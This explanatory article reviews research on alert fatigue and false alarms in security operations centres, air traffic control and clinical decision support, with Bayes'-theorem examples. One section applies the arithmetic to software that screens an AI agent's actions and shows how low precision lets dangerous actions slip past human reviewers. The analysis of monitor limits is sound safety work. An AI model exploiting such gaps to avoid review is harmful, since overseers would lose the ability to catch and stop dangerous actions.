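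None of the known attacks went undetected because analysts ignored an alert. The center knew of 11 successful attacks over the four years, and it detected seven of them through the tool's alerts. On one of those days, someone was using an internal account to mine bitcoin, and the center found the activity through the one relevant alert among 24,921. In the other four attacks, the tool produced no alert about the attack itself. Account owners reported two of them, and the center learned of the other two from other tools or people.

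However, the list contains only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. If an analyst dismissed an alert about an intrusion that never came to light, that alert is probably among the 3.4 million with an unknown cause. Planting attacks can avoid this problem. Rosso and colleagues built a tool that inserts artificial attacks into the traffic a SOC monitors, so the organisers know what the analysts should have found. They tested it on 124 students, and it correctly distinguished a well-configured SOC from a badly configured one. The same method could measure how often professionals miss attacks during an ordinary week.

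### An experiment with 50% and 86% false alarms

Layman and Roden tested whether more false alarms make people worse at triage, and reported the results in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023). An earlier paper, *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020), describes the alarms they used. In 2019 they recruited 52 people through computing mailing lists, security courses and the information security office at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. They excluded one person who failed an attention check, leaving 51.

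The participants played junior analysts and chose whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst. Every alarm was for "impossible travel", meaning that someone had logged in to the same account from two cities in less time than the journey takes. One true alarm showed logins from Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart, both through ordinary fixed connections. In one false alarm, the logins came from Miami and London within an hour, but the Miami login was from a mobile phone, and phones abroad sometimes connect through their home country. The participants had a playbook that explained this and listed typical travel times.

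The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. Each participant judged 50 alarms, not counting two attention checks. In one group half of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. Nobody told the participants how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| True and false alarms shown to each | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
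| Sensitivity, mean (median) | 78% (83%) | 69% (86%) |
| Precision, mean (median) | 80% (80%) | 42% (33%) |
| Correct decisions, mean (median) | 75% (74%) | 76% (76%) |
| Minutes taken, mean (median) | 14.0 (13.4) | 19.3 (18.8) |

Sensitivity and precision here describe the participants' escalations, not the software's alerts, so sensitivity corresponds to the catch rate. The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in sensitivity was not (p = 0.098).

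The fall in precision looks dramatic, and Layman and Roden conclude that a system with 50% false alarms would make analysts considerably more accurate. But precision depends on the mix of alarms as well as on the person judging them. An average precision of 80% means four correct escalations for every wrong one. Since the first group saw equal numbers of true and false alarms, its members were about four times as likely to escalate a true alarm as a false one. Suppose that people with exactly this ability judge 7 true alarms and 43 false ones:

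- correct escalations per wrong one = 4 × 7/43 = 0.65
- precision = 0.65/(1 + 0.65) = 39%

The lower base rate alone therefore cuts precision from 80% to about 39%, a loss of 41 percentage points, without anyone's judgement getting worse. Mean precision actually fell by 38 points and median precision by 47, so the lower base rate explains all of the fall in the mean and nearly nine tenths of the fall in the median.

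The share of correct decisions supports the same conclusion, since it was almost identical in the two groups. Combined with the mean sensitivities, it implies that participants wrongly escalated about 28% of the false alarms in the first group and 23% in the second. These figures are rough because averages across people do not combine exactly, but they don't suggest that the second group was worse at recognising false alarms. Its members made more wrong escalations because they saw 43 false alarms instead of 25. The same arithmetic underlies the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson's argument about rare attacks, explained in the next section.

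It is less clear whether the second group missed more attacks. Its mean sensitivity was nine points lower, but its median was slightly higher. Each member saw only seven true alarms, so one miss lowered their sensitivity by 14 points. With so few alarms and people, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real decline.

The result for time fits less well with the usual picture of fatigue. People who faced more false alarms took about 40% longer at the median, averaging 21.4 seconds per alarm instead of 15.6, so they did not start clicking through the list. Perhaps they worked harder because they trusted the system less, or perhaps false alarms take longer to check. Participants in general sped up as the session went on, which could reflect practice or tiredness. But each session lasted only about an hour, and most alert fatigue, if it exists, would develop over weeks or months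 of work.

### The warning at Target

The best-known example of an unheeded security alert is the malware warning at Target in 2013. The retailer had installed the $1.6 million detection tool from the security company FireEye only months before the theft. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alert to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The detection software and the first stage of triage had both worked, but the process failed at the next stage, which should receive only the alerts worth a closer look.

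Researchers who retell the story disagree about why the main SOC did not act. Kokulu and colleagues write that it was "for unknown reasons". Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the alert, and note that many SOCs distrust automatic responses because of the high number of false positives. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper about AI triage, presents the breach as an example of the danger of being overwhelmed by noise, and cites press reports from 2014.

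The breach is good evidence that a correct and escalated warning can lead to no action, but weak evidence that the number of alerts was to blame. The Minneapolis staff may have been overloaded, distrusted their new tool, or examined the alert and misjudged it. To tell which, we would need to know how many other alerts they were handling and what they did with this one.

### Surveys of ignored alerts

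Companies that sell security software often publish surveys about alerts that analysts ignore or cannot keep up with. Yang and colleagues cite a typical figure in a conference presentation. In an industry survey of 2,303 security staff, 51% felt that their team was overwhelmed. That feeling may matter for staff turnover, but the figure does not show how many alerts went unread or whether any of them concerned an attack.

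Asking analysts what share of alerts they ignore would not help much. They would have to estimate it from memory, and when Alahmadi and colleagues collected estimates of a similar quantity, the answers ranged from 1% to 25%. "Ignored" could also mean that nobody opened the alert, that a filter closed it along with thousands of others, or that an analyst glanced at it and correctly recognised a routine scan. Unless someone investigates a sample of the ignored alerts, a high figure could reflect either negligence or efficient work. The companies that commission such surveys also usually sell a remedy, so they have a reason to choose questions that make the problem look large.

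Counts of alerts are better evidence, even when they come from a vendor. SC Media reports that the security company Arctic Wolf examined more than 10,000 customer environments and found that 71% of the alerts customers received between May 2024 and April 2025 were false alarms. This figure still doesn't measure how many alerts people ignored.

Some SOCs that began scoring alerts by risk say this cut their alerts by 80%, and one reports an 800-fold reduction. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, call this evidence anecdotal. A SOC can easily cut alerts by switching rules off, so these figures mean little without a count of the attacks missed after the change.

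### What AI triage does to workload and missed attacks

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) provides both figures for a system in daily use at Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' networks and employs two of the three researchers. AACT uses machine learning to learn from how analysts handled similar alerts. For each new alert, it calculates how often analysts investigated alerts of the same type, or involving the same user or machine, over the past day, week and month. It then estimates how likely an analyst is to investigate the new alert. If the estimate is below a chosen threshold, the system closes the alert before anyone sees it.

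Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and reduced the number shown to analysts by 61%. It closed 1.36% of the alerts that should have been investigated (its false negative rate). To measure this rate, the company still sent analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. It sampled equally from every type of alert so that rare types were included. A rate from such a sample describes the whole queue only if the calculation gives more weight to common types.

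A wrongly closed alert does not always mean a missed attack, because one intrusion often sets off several alerts. In all but two of the cases where AACT wrongly closed an alert, it correctly kept another from the same incident. Both exceptions occurred because analysts had previously mislabelled alerts. AACT predicts what analysts would do, and analysts also judge the sample used to test it. If they habitually dismiss some kind of real attack, the system will learn to dismiss it too, and the false negative rate will not include those misses.

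Systems built on large language models can investigate an alert themselves by searching the logs, as an analyst would. *CORTEX* notes that vendors already advertise large gains in speed. Tsegai and colleagues tested how reliable such investigations are by replaying four days of recorded activity from a test network, including a staged attack. They had AI agents investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack.

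The researchers first tried five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning. Each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%, partly because the agents treated an empty search as a sign of safety. When their searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

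These five designs escalated only 8.5% to 14.0% of the alerts, which would have greatly reduced the analysts' workload. But 18% of the alerts came from the attack, so the designs were bound to miss some of those, and measuring only the number of alerts removed would not have revealed this.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a decision, and another carries out the searches. A third, which took no part in the reasoning behind the proposal, challenges it. A fourth makes the final decision, and needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. It worked almost as well with a small open-weight model, so most of the improvement seems to come from how the work is organised.

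The 3.1% miss rate is probably a poor guide to how many attacks AIDA would miss in a working SOC. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules about failed requests to a web server, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. A simple filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The comparison between designs is still useful, because nobody could have known to write that filter without seeing which alerts were attacks, and the five simpler designs did badly on the same alerts. But only five attack alerts came from any other rule, and only two concerned an intruder gaining administrator powers, which is the kind of event a SOC most needs to catch.

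AIDA's effect on workload is easier to estimate. It wrongly escalated about 1% of the harmless alerts. At that rate, it would send NCSA's analysts roughly 150 harmless alerts a day in place of most of the 13,800 left after the center's automatic blocking. Nine people could realistically investigate 150.

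## Why rare dangers produce mostly false alerts

When dangerous cases are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts, because the small share of safe cases it flags by mistake can outnumber all the dangerous ones. At the supercomputing center described above, only one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack, but that alone does not mean the detector was bad.

### Precision from Bayes' theorem

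Suppose that software screens N cases. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. There are bN dangerous cases, and the software flags sbN of them. It also flags f(1 − b)N of the (1 − b)N safe cases. Precision is the number of dangerous cases flagged divided by the number of all cases flagged, and N cancels out:

precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, which relates the probability of an alert given danger (the sensitivity) to the probability of danger given an alert (the precision). The 100 actions in the first section have a base rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%, so the precision is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18) = 25%, the same result as counting the actions in the table.

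A second version makes it easier to see what matters:

true alerts per false alert = b/(1 − b) × s/f

If the base rate falls by a factor of 100, the software needs a false positive rate about 100 times lower to keep the same precision. Better sensitivity can't make up the difference, because sensitivity can't exceed 100%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess badly at such problems. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging the result by the test's accuracy and neglecting how rare the disease is.

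### Axelsson's intrusion detector

Axelsson applied this reasoning to a small computer installation with a few dozen users, which might log 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in 10 records, so the base rate was 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%.

A detector that flagged all 20 of those records and 0.001% of the harmless ones would produce 10 false alerts, and its precision would be about two thirds. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, precision would fall only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rose to 0.1%, even a detector that caught all 20 would have a precision of about 2%. Axelsson grouped the records into events of 10 each, so this would mean about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

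One security officer might manage to investigate about 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson believed that with such low precision the officer would quickly learn to ignore them all. This is a psychological claim that the arithmetic does not establish. He acknowledged that nobody had yet tested it experimentally in intrusion detection, and relied on research from power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. But when Layman and Roden later ran an experiment, participants who faced 86% false alarms spent more time on each alarm.

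Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that detectors that look for unusual behaviour rather than known attack patterns still mostly had false positive rates of around 1%, and only rarely 0.1%. He considered a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.37% of those packets, it would produce roughly 443,000 false alerts an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour, the network would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift.

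No organisation works this way, and Erbacher notes that detectors which examine whole sessions instead of single packets have less of a problem. Analysts may also be able to dismiss many false alerts at a glance, though he says researchers assume this without testing it. He also found that some papers used "false alarm rate" for the share of alerts that are false, and others for the share of attacks missed. If a paper reports a rate of 1%, nearly all of the alerts could therefore be real, or nearly all could be false.

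### Ten dangerous actions among 10,000

The same calculation applies to software that screens an AI agent's actions. In an invented example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the software flags 9 of those 10. The table shows how precision changes with the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Safe actions flagged | Dangerous actions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
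| 5% | 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 8.3% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 9 | 15.3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 47.4% |

If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the software flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, a reviewer would see about 56 false alerts for each real one. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% makes precision, the share of alerts that are real, about 27 times higher, but slightly more than half of the alerts are still false. To reach 90% precision, the software could wrongly flag only one of the 9,990 safe actions.

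Each row of the table assumes a better detector, not the same detector with a stricter threshold, which would also miss more dangers. Suppose the first row's detector gives each action a risk score, and the scores of safe and dangerous actions follow two normal curves of equal width. Raising its threshold until it flagged only 0.1% of safe actions would make it catch about 4 of the 10 dangerous actions instead of 9, with a precision of about 30%. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) notes that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have low precision.

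Software that stops an agent at every command of a certain type, without checking for signs of danger, may do no better than chance. If dangerous actions are no more common among those commands than elsewhere, the precision of its approval requests equals the base rate of 0.1%.

### How people respond to alarms that are often false

After many false alarms, people tend to ignore new ones or respond late, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured it in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* by interrupting 138 undergraduates during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or to none.

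Matching, or responding to the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random quarter of them makes the right decision 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), while a person who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. If a missed danger is much worse than a wasted response, responding to every alarm may be better still. At least one of these two alternatives is always as good as matching or better.

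In real work, people can often check an alarm before they act. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how much this matters in four experiments with 256 participants. They ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the product. The system always had a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%. The researchers changed only how many containers were faulty, which gave the alarms a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Participants earned two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one.

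In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. When precision was 10%, they responded to about 16% of alarms by the second half of the session, which looks like probability matching. But the average combined several strategies. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

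In the second experiment, 80 students could spend about eight seconds looking up whether an alarm was true. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked most of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. But checking left less time for the arithmetic. Students in the three groups with the least precise alarms completed an average of about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

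Making the check take about 14 seconds changed little, but when participants were given a third task, those whose alarms had a precision of 10% ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Participants still checked most alarms at a precision of 30%. Low precision alone therefore does not make people ignore alarms, at least over a short session. It also matters how easily they can check an alarm and how much other work they have.

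### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways people can trust an alarm system. Compliance is acting when a warning appears, and reliance is taking no precautions while the system is silent. In theory, compliance should depend on precision, the share of warnings that are correct, and reliance on how often silence means safety. False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, while missed dangers should reduce only reliance.

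People don't follow the theory exactly. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students partly adjusted to how informative a warning was but kept responding to worthless warnings until the experiment ended.

Dixon and Wickens then had pilots fly a simulated drone while an aid watched four gauges for failures. Missed failures affected only reliance, but false alarms seemed to reduce both compliance and reliance. The evidence was statistically weak, so Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) ran a more sensitive test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They asked 32 students to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and report when a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's aid caught all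 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the fourth group's aid missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms.

Students whose aid was prone to false alarms took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, so they were checking the gauge, though not always successfully. They detected failures less accurately than students who had no aid.

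This aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. But even while it was silent, they controlled the joystick worse than students with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept glancing at the gauge. False alarms can therefore distract people between alerts as well as during them. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may damage trust in the whole system.

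Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. Their participants trusted the system's green light when it was usually right, no matter how many of its red lights were false. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results, but it is unclear from these two studies how generally false alarms reduce people's trust that no alarm means no danger.

When dangers are rare, nearly every action the software leaves unflagged is safe, however good or bad the software is. In the example of 10,000 actions with a 5% false positive rate, only one of about 9,490 unflagged actions is dangerous. But software that never flagged anything would also be right 99.9% of the time. So a user who comes to trust an agent because nothing bad has happened during a long period without alerts has learned very little about how well the software detects danger.

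### Rare targets are easy to miss

Low precision may also make it harder to notice a real danger while looking straight at it. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in crowded images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. Observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did (recounted in Fleck and Mitroff, 2007, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*). This is called the low-prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms. According to *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), this suggests that they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target and also give up searching sooner.

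Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of the misses were mistaken key presses. Someone who has pressed "no target" hundreds of times may press it again an instant before recognising the target. They asked 20 people to look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could reverse an answer by pressing a key during the next trial.

| Images with a target | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
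|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When people could correct their mistakes, the differences between the rows were no longer statistically significant. But when Wolfe's group penalised people for answering too quickly, miss rates stayed relatively high, so haste may not be the whole explanation. A chance to correct mistakes helps only if it comes before the consequences. If an agent runs a command as soon as the user approves it, the command may finish before the user has second thoughts.

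For a reviewer who sees only alerts, the prevalence of real dangers is the alerts' precision. In the example of 10,000 actions, precision was 1.8% at the highest false positive rate and 47.4% at the lowest, close to the 2% and 50% prevalence that Fleck and Mitroff used. If the miss rates they found when participants could not correct their answers applied here, the reviewer would miss about 3 of the 9 flagged dangers at 1.8% precision and about 1 at 47.4%. This is only an illustration, because reading a command is not much like looking for a hammer in a picture.

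People may miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of this gap may exist because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

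### When ignoring an alert is rational

Whether an alert is worth checking depends on more than its precision. Let p be the precision, L the loss if a real danger goes ahead, c the cost of checking one alert, and q the probability that a check stops a real danger. Ignoring an alert has an expected loss of pL. Checking it reduces that loss by pqL but costs c. Checking is therefore better when

pqL > c, or equivalently p > c/(qL)

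In the first row of the table, 9 of the 509 alerts are real. If a check costs $5 of somebody's time and always works, checking every alert costs about $2,500. If each missed danger would cost $10,000, the checks prevent $90,000 of losses, so ignoring the alerts would be a serious mistake even though more than 98% of them are false. If each missed danger would cost only $200, the checks prevent just $1,800 of losses, and the reviewer would do better to ignore every alert. Checking breaks even when each missed danger would cost about $283.

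But it is usually possible to check only some of the alerts. Suppose that 100 of the 509 alerts concern deleted files, and that these include 8 of the 9 dangers. With a loss of $200 per danger, checking only those 100 costs $500 and prevents $1,600 of losses. The other 409 alerts, about 80% of the total, would cost over $2,000 to check and contain only one danger, so the best policy is to ignore them. Checking is worthwhile here only because the deletion alerts can be separated from the rest. Ignoring them too, because most alerts are false, would give up a net saving of $1,100.

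A quick look can be enough to make such a distinction. Reading the number of pills in the UCSF antibiotic order would have taken a few seconds, even if fully reviewing every dose alert would have taken far too long.

Limited time can also force people to ignore alerts worth checking. A reviewer who has time for 50 checks a day and picks at random from the 509 alerts will find on average about one of the 9 dangers. Greater diligence would not help much, because there are too many alerts to check. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave 19 alerts, and the reviewer could check them all.

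Manzey and colleagues similarly concluded from their first experiment that ignoring alarms that were right less than half the time gave the most correct decisions, provided participants couldn't check the alarms and the two kinds of mistake were equally serious. They add that this is not rational for safety if a miss is far worse than a false alarm. In that case they recommend telling operators to respond to every alarm, as airlines already do with the system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision.

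These calculations also assume that whoever spends time checking an alert would also suffer the loss if a danger were missed. A doctor who overrides an alert saves a few seconds, while the patient bears the risk. Overriding may therefore be rational for a busy doctor even when it isn't for the hospital.

The base rate can also change, especially when an opponent knows how people treat alarms. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should try to get past an electronic alarm during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and less likely to react. If a security team ignores alerts because few of last month's were real, that policy can fail as soon as an attack begins, and a team that no longer checks any alerts may not notice the change.

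### Whether experts behave like students

Most of these experiments used students, who worked for an hour or two and risked at most a few euros or dollars. Experts know more about which alarms matter, can often use other information and have much more to lose from a mistake, so they may resist the cry-wolf effect. The best evidence that they do comes from air traffic control.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data around 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and their aircraft did not lose safe separation more often. In many cases, the controllers had acted before the alert appeared.

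This is encouraging, but 53% is far higher than the precision in most of the examples above, and controllers could see the aircraft for themselves. Their situation resembles that of the students in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, who also checked alarms conscientiously. The result does not show what controllers would do if 98% of their alerts were false. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, although many were very brief.

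In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) reviewed 313 conflict alerts at another air traffic service and classed nearly all of them as false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73% said false alerts increased their workload, and 38% said the alerts made them less aware of the traffic situation. These survey answers are the controllers' impressions, not measurements of missed conflicts.

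Expertise seems to offer less protection against the low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large laboratory study from 2003 in which prevalence did not significantly affect how accurately radiologists detected disease. They also note that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, compared with less than three seconds per image in their own experiment. But in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested radiologists during real clinical work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, so half of the cases they saw showed cancer.

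The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in a later test session, according to HealthManagement.org's *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. They may have read more carefully or called more cases suspicious because they knew it was a test, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, their miss rate was higher in the clinic despite years of training and the prospect of missing a cancer.

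## What alert fatigue is and whether it has been shown

Alert fatigue means a decline in appropriate responses to alerts. Several studies provide fairly good evidence that people respond to a smaller share of at least some alerts after receiving many of them. The evidence about the cause is much weaker, because few studies have checked whether people should have acted on the alerts they dismissed. A doctor who dismisses more alerts this year than last may have stopped paying attention, or may have learned which ones are useless.

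### How researchers have measured it

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for the criteria researchers use to decide whether alert fatigue is present. They searched systematic reviews, assuming these would contain standard definitions. Only one of the 22 reviews they included gave an operational definition (a rule for telling from data whether fatigue has occurred), and that definition used the number of alerts as a proxy. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts and ten reported the override rate, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

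A large number of alerts may cause fatigue, but it doesn't show that clinicians are fatigued. A hospital that measures fatigue by counting alerts will find less of it whenever it removes alerts, however clinicians respond to the rest. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* reports under the heading "Alert Fatigue" that one alert appeared 1.12 times per patient before a redesign and 4.92 times after. By this measure, fatigue more than quadrupled. But clinicians clicked the alert's link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, so clicks per appearance fell from about 60% to 14%. That drop would look like severe fatigue to anyone who measured only the response rate, even though clinicians used the link as often as before.

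Definitions differ too. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes one that requires a decline over time as a physician repeatedly sees a particular type of alert. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, instead include high override rates and a shift from deliberate thinking to mental shortcuts. They rate the evidence for alert fatigue as strong, but their definition would also count correct dismissals of useless alerts as fatigue.

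An Australian hospital doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that nobody relied on them, "so there's no fatigue involved". Someone who defines fatigue as a mental state would agree, but someone who defines it by behaviour could call this an extreme case.

### A fall in appropriate responses

Ray and colleagues propose a measure that would distinguish fatigue from a high override rate. Reviewers would judge whether each acceptance or override of an alert was appropriate. Researchers would establish a baseline rate of appropriate responses and track it over time. A statistically significant and sustained fall would indicate fatigue if it remained after they accounted for other influences, such as a seasonal rise in workload. The size of the fall would show how severe the fatigue was.

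Ray and colleagues call this proposal hypothetical. It assumes that fatigue takes time to build up, and nobody has tested whether such falls correlate with large numbers of irrelevant alerts, or with separate measures of overload, distrust and desensitisation. A baseline may also be hard to find, because clinicians who have used alerts for years could already be fatigued when the measurements start.

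The rate of appropriate responses can also mislead when the mix of alerts changes. Suppose 80 of every 100 alerts are irrelevant, and a doctor who reads them all responds appropriately to 85. The hospital then adds more alerts, so that 90 of every 100 are irrelevant, and the doctor stops reading them and overrides them all. The rate rises from 85% to 90%, even though the doctor now misses every alert that matters. Something similar may have happened in the Boston intensive care units, where reviewers judged far more kidney-alert overrides appropriate after the hospital changed its software. Researchers could avoid this problem by calculating the rate separately for alerts that called for action, which would give a catch rate.

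### Four explanations of a dismissed alert

People may dismiss an alert because of overload, meaning they have more information than they have time or attention to deal with. They may also dismiss it because of habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence, or learned distrust, where they no longer expect the system's alerts to be useful because they have found it is usually wrong. Or they may have judged correctly that the alert is irrelevant to the case at hand. The table shows roughly what to expect if each were the only cause.

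| Explanation | Workload | Repetition | Time | Alert type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Responses fall when work or alerts pile up | Matters only by adding to the load | No decline if the load is constant | Useful alerts suffer along with useless ones |
| Habituation | Responses fall even when work is light | Each exposure weakens the response, the first few most | Decline, with some recovery after a break | Worst for alerts that are frequent or look alike |
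| Learned distrust | Little effect | Matters only if earlier alerts proved false | Decline until people know how reliable the alerts are | Worst for unreliable types, but may spread to others |
| Correct judgement | No effect | People dismiss repeats about a question they have already settled | No decline unless the patients or the alerts change | Large differences, which follow relevance |

Several of these explanations can apply at once. A busy doctor may be more likely to act out of habit, and the habit may have begun as a series of correct judgements. But they call for different remedies. A new alert design might overcome habituation, but it would do little for a doctor who has read the alert and rightly disagrees with it.

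### Workload and competing alerts

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue, overload and habituation (which they call desensitisation). They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

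Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits per year were no less likely to accept reminders. But for each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood of accepting any one of them was 30% lower (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats of this kind. The results were weaker for drug alerts, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of those, which left little room for a further decline.

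The 30% figure may simply reflect limited time, rather than clinicians reading each reminder less carefully when there are more of them. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If clinicians have time to act on only a fixed number per visit, an increase from 3.2 to 4.2 would by itself cut the acceptance rate by 24%, which is well within the confidence interval. This would still be a kind of overload, but clinicians might be choosing the most important reminders and leaving the rest for another day.

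The finding on repeats is also ambiguous. Clinicians who had overridden the first instance of a reminder overrode later ones 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted the first. For drug alerts the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Clinicians may have overridden repeats out of habit, or because their first decision was sensible and still applied. Ancker and colleagues treated repeats as probably uninformative and did not review whether individual overrides were right.

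The study also does not rule out an effect of workload, because the number of visits in a year is a poor guide to how rushed a clinician is at a given moment, and the records contained nothing about time pressure or interruptions. Experiments can vary these directly. In the simulated chemical plant described earlier, participants whose alarms were mostly false checked them conscientiously until the researchers added a third task. Ancker and colleagues describe a randomised trial of public health messages in which each additional message per week lowered the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

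Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, found a smaller effect of competing alerts. They studied one alert at UCLA Health, a Californian hospital group, across 55,649 visits to 418 physicians. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression, and it did not interrupt the physician. After adjustment for differences between patients and physicians, physicians used the alert in 35% of visits with no other alerts and 30% of visits with three or more others. The effect of competing alerts was clear only among physicians who had seen a moderate number of alerts in the previous three months. Physicians who had seen the most alerts rarely used this one, whether or not others appeared.

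### Responses over weeks and months

If people habituate to an alert or learn to distrust it, they should respond to it less as they see more of it. Ancker and colleagues looked for this decline in six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study. The response rate peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. Late in the season, more of those patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Response rates for two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the other three showed no clear pattern. This counts against rapid habituation, but the analysis included only 46 clinicians. They already received thousands of reminders a year, so they may have been used to reminders in general before these six were introduced.

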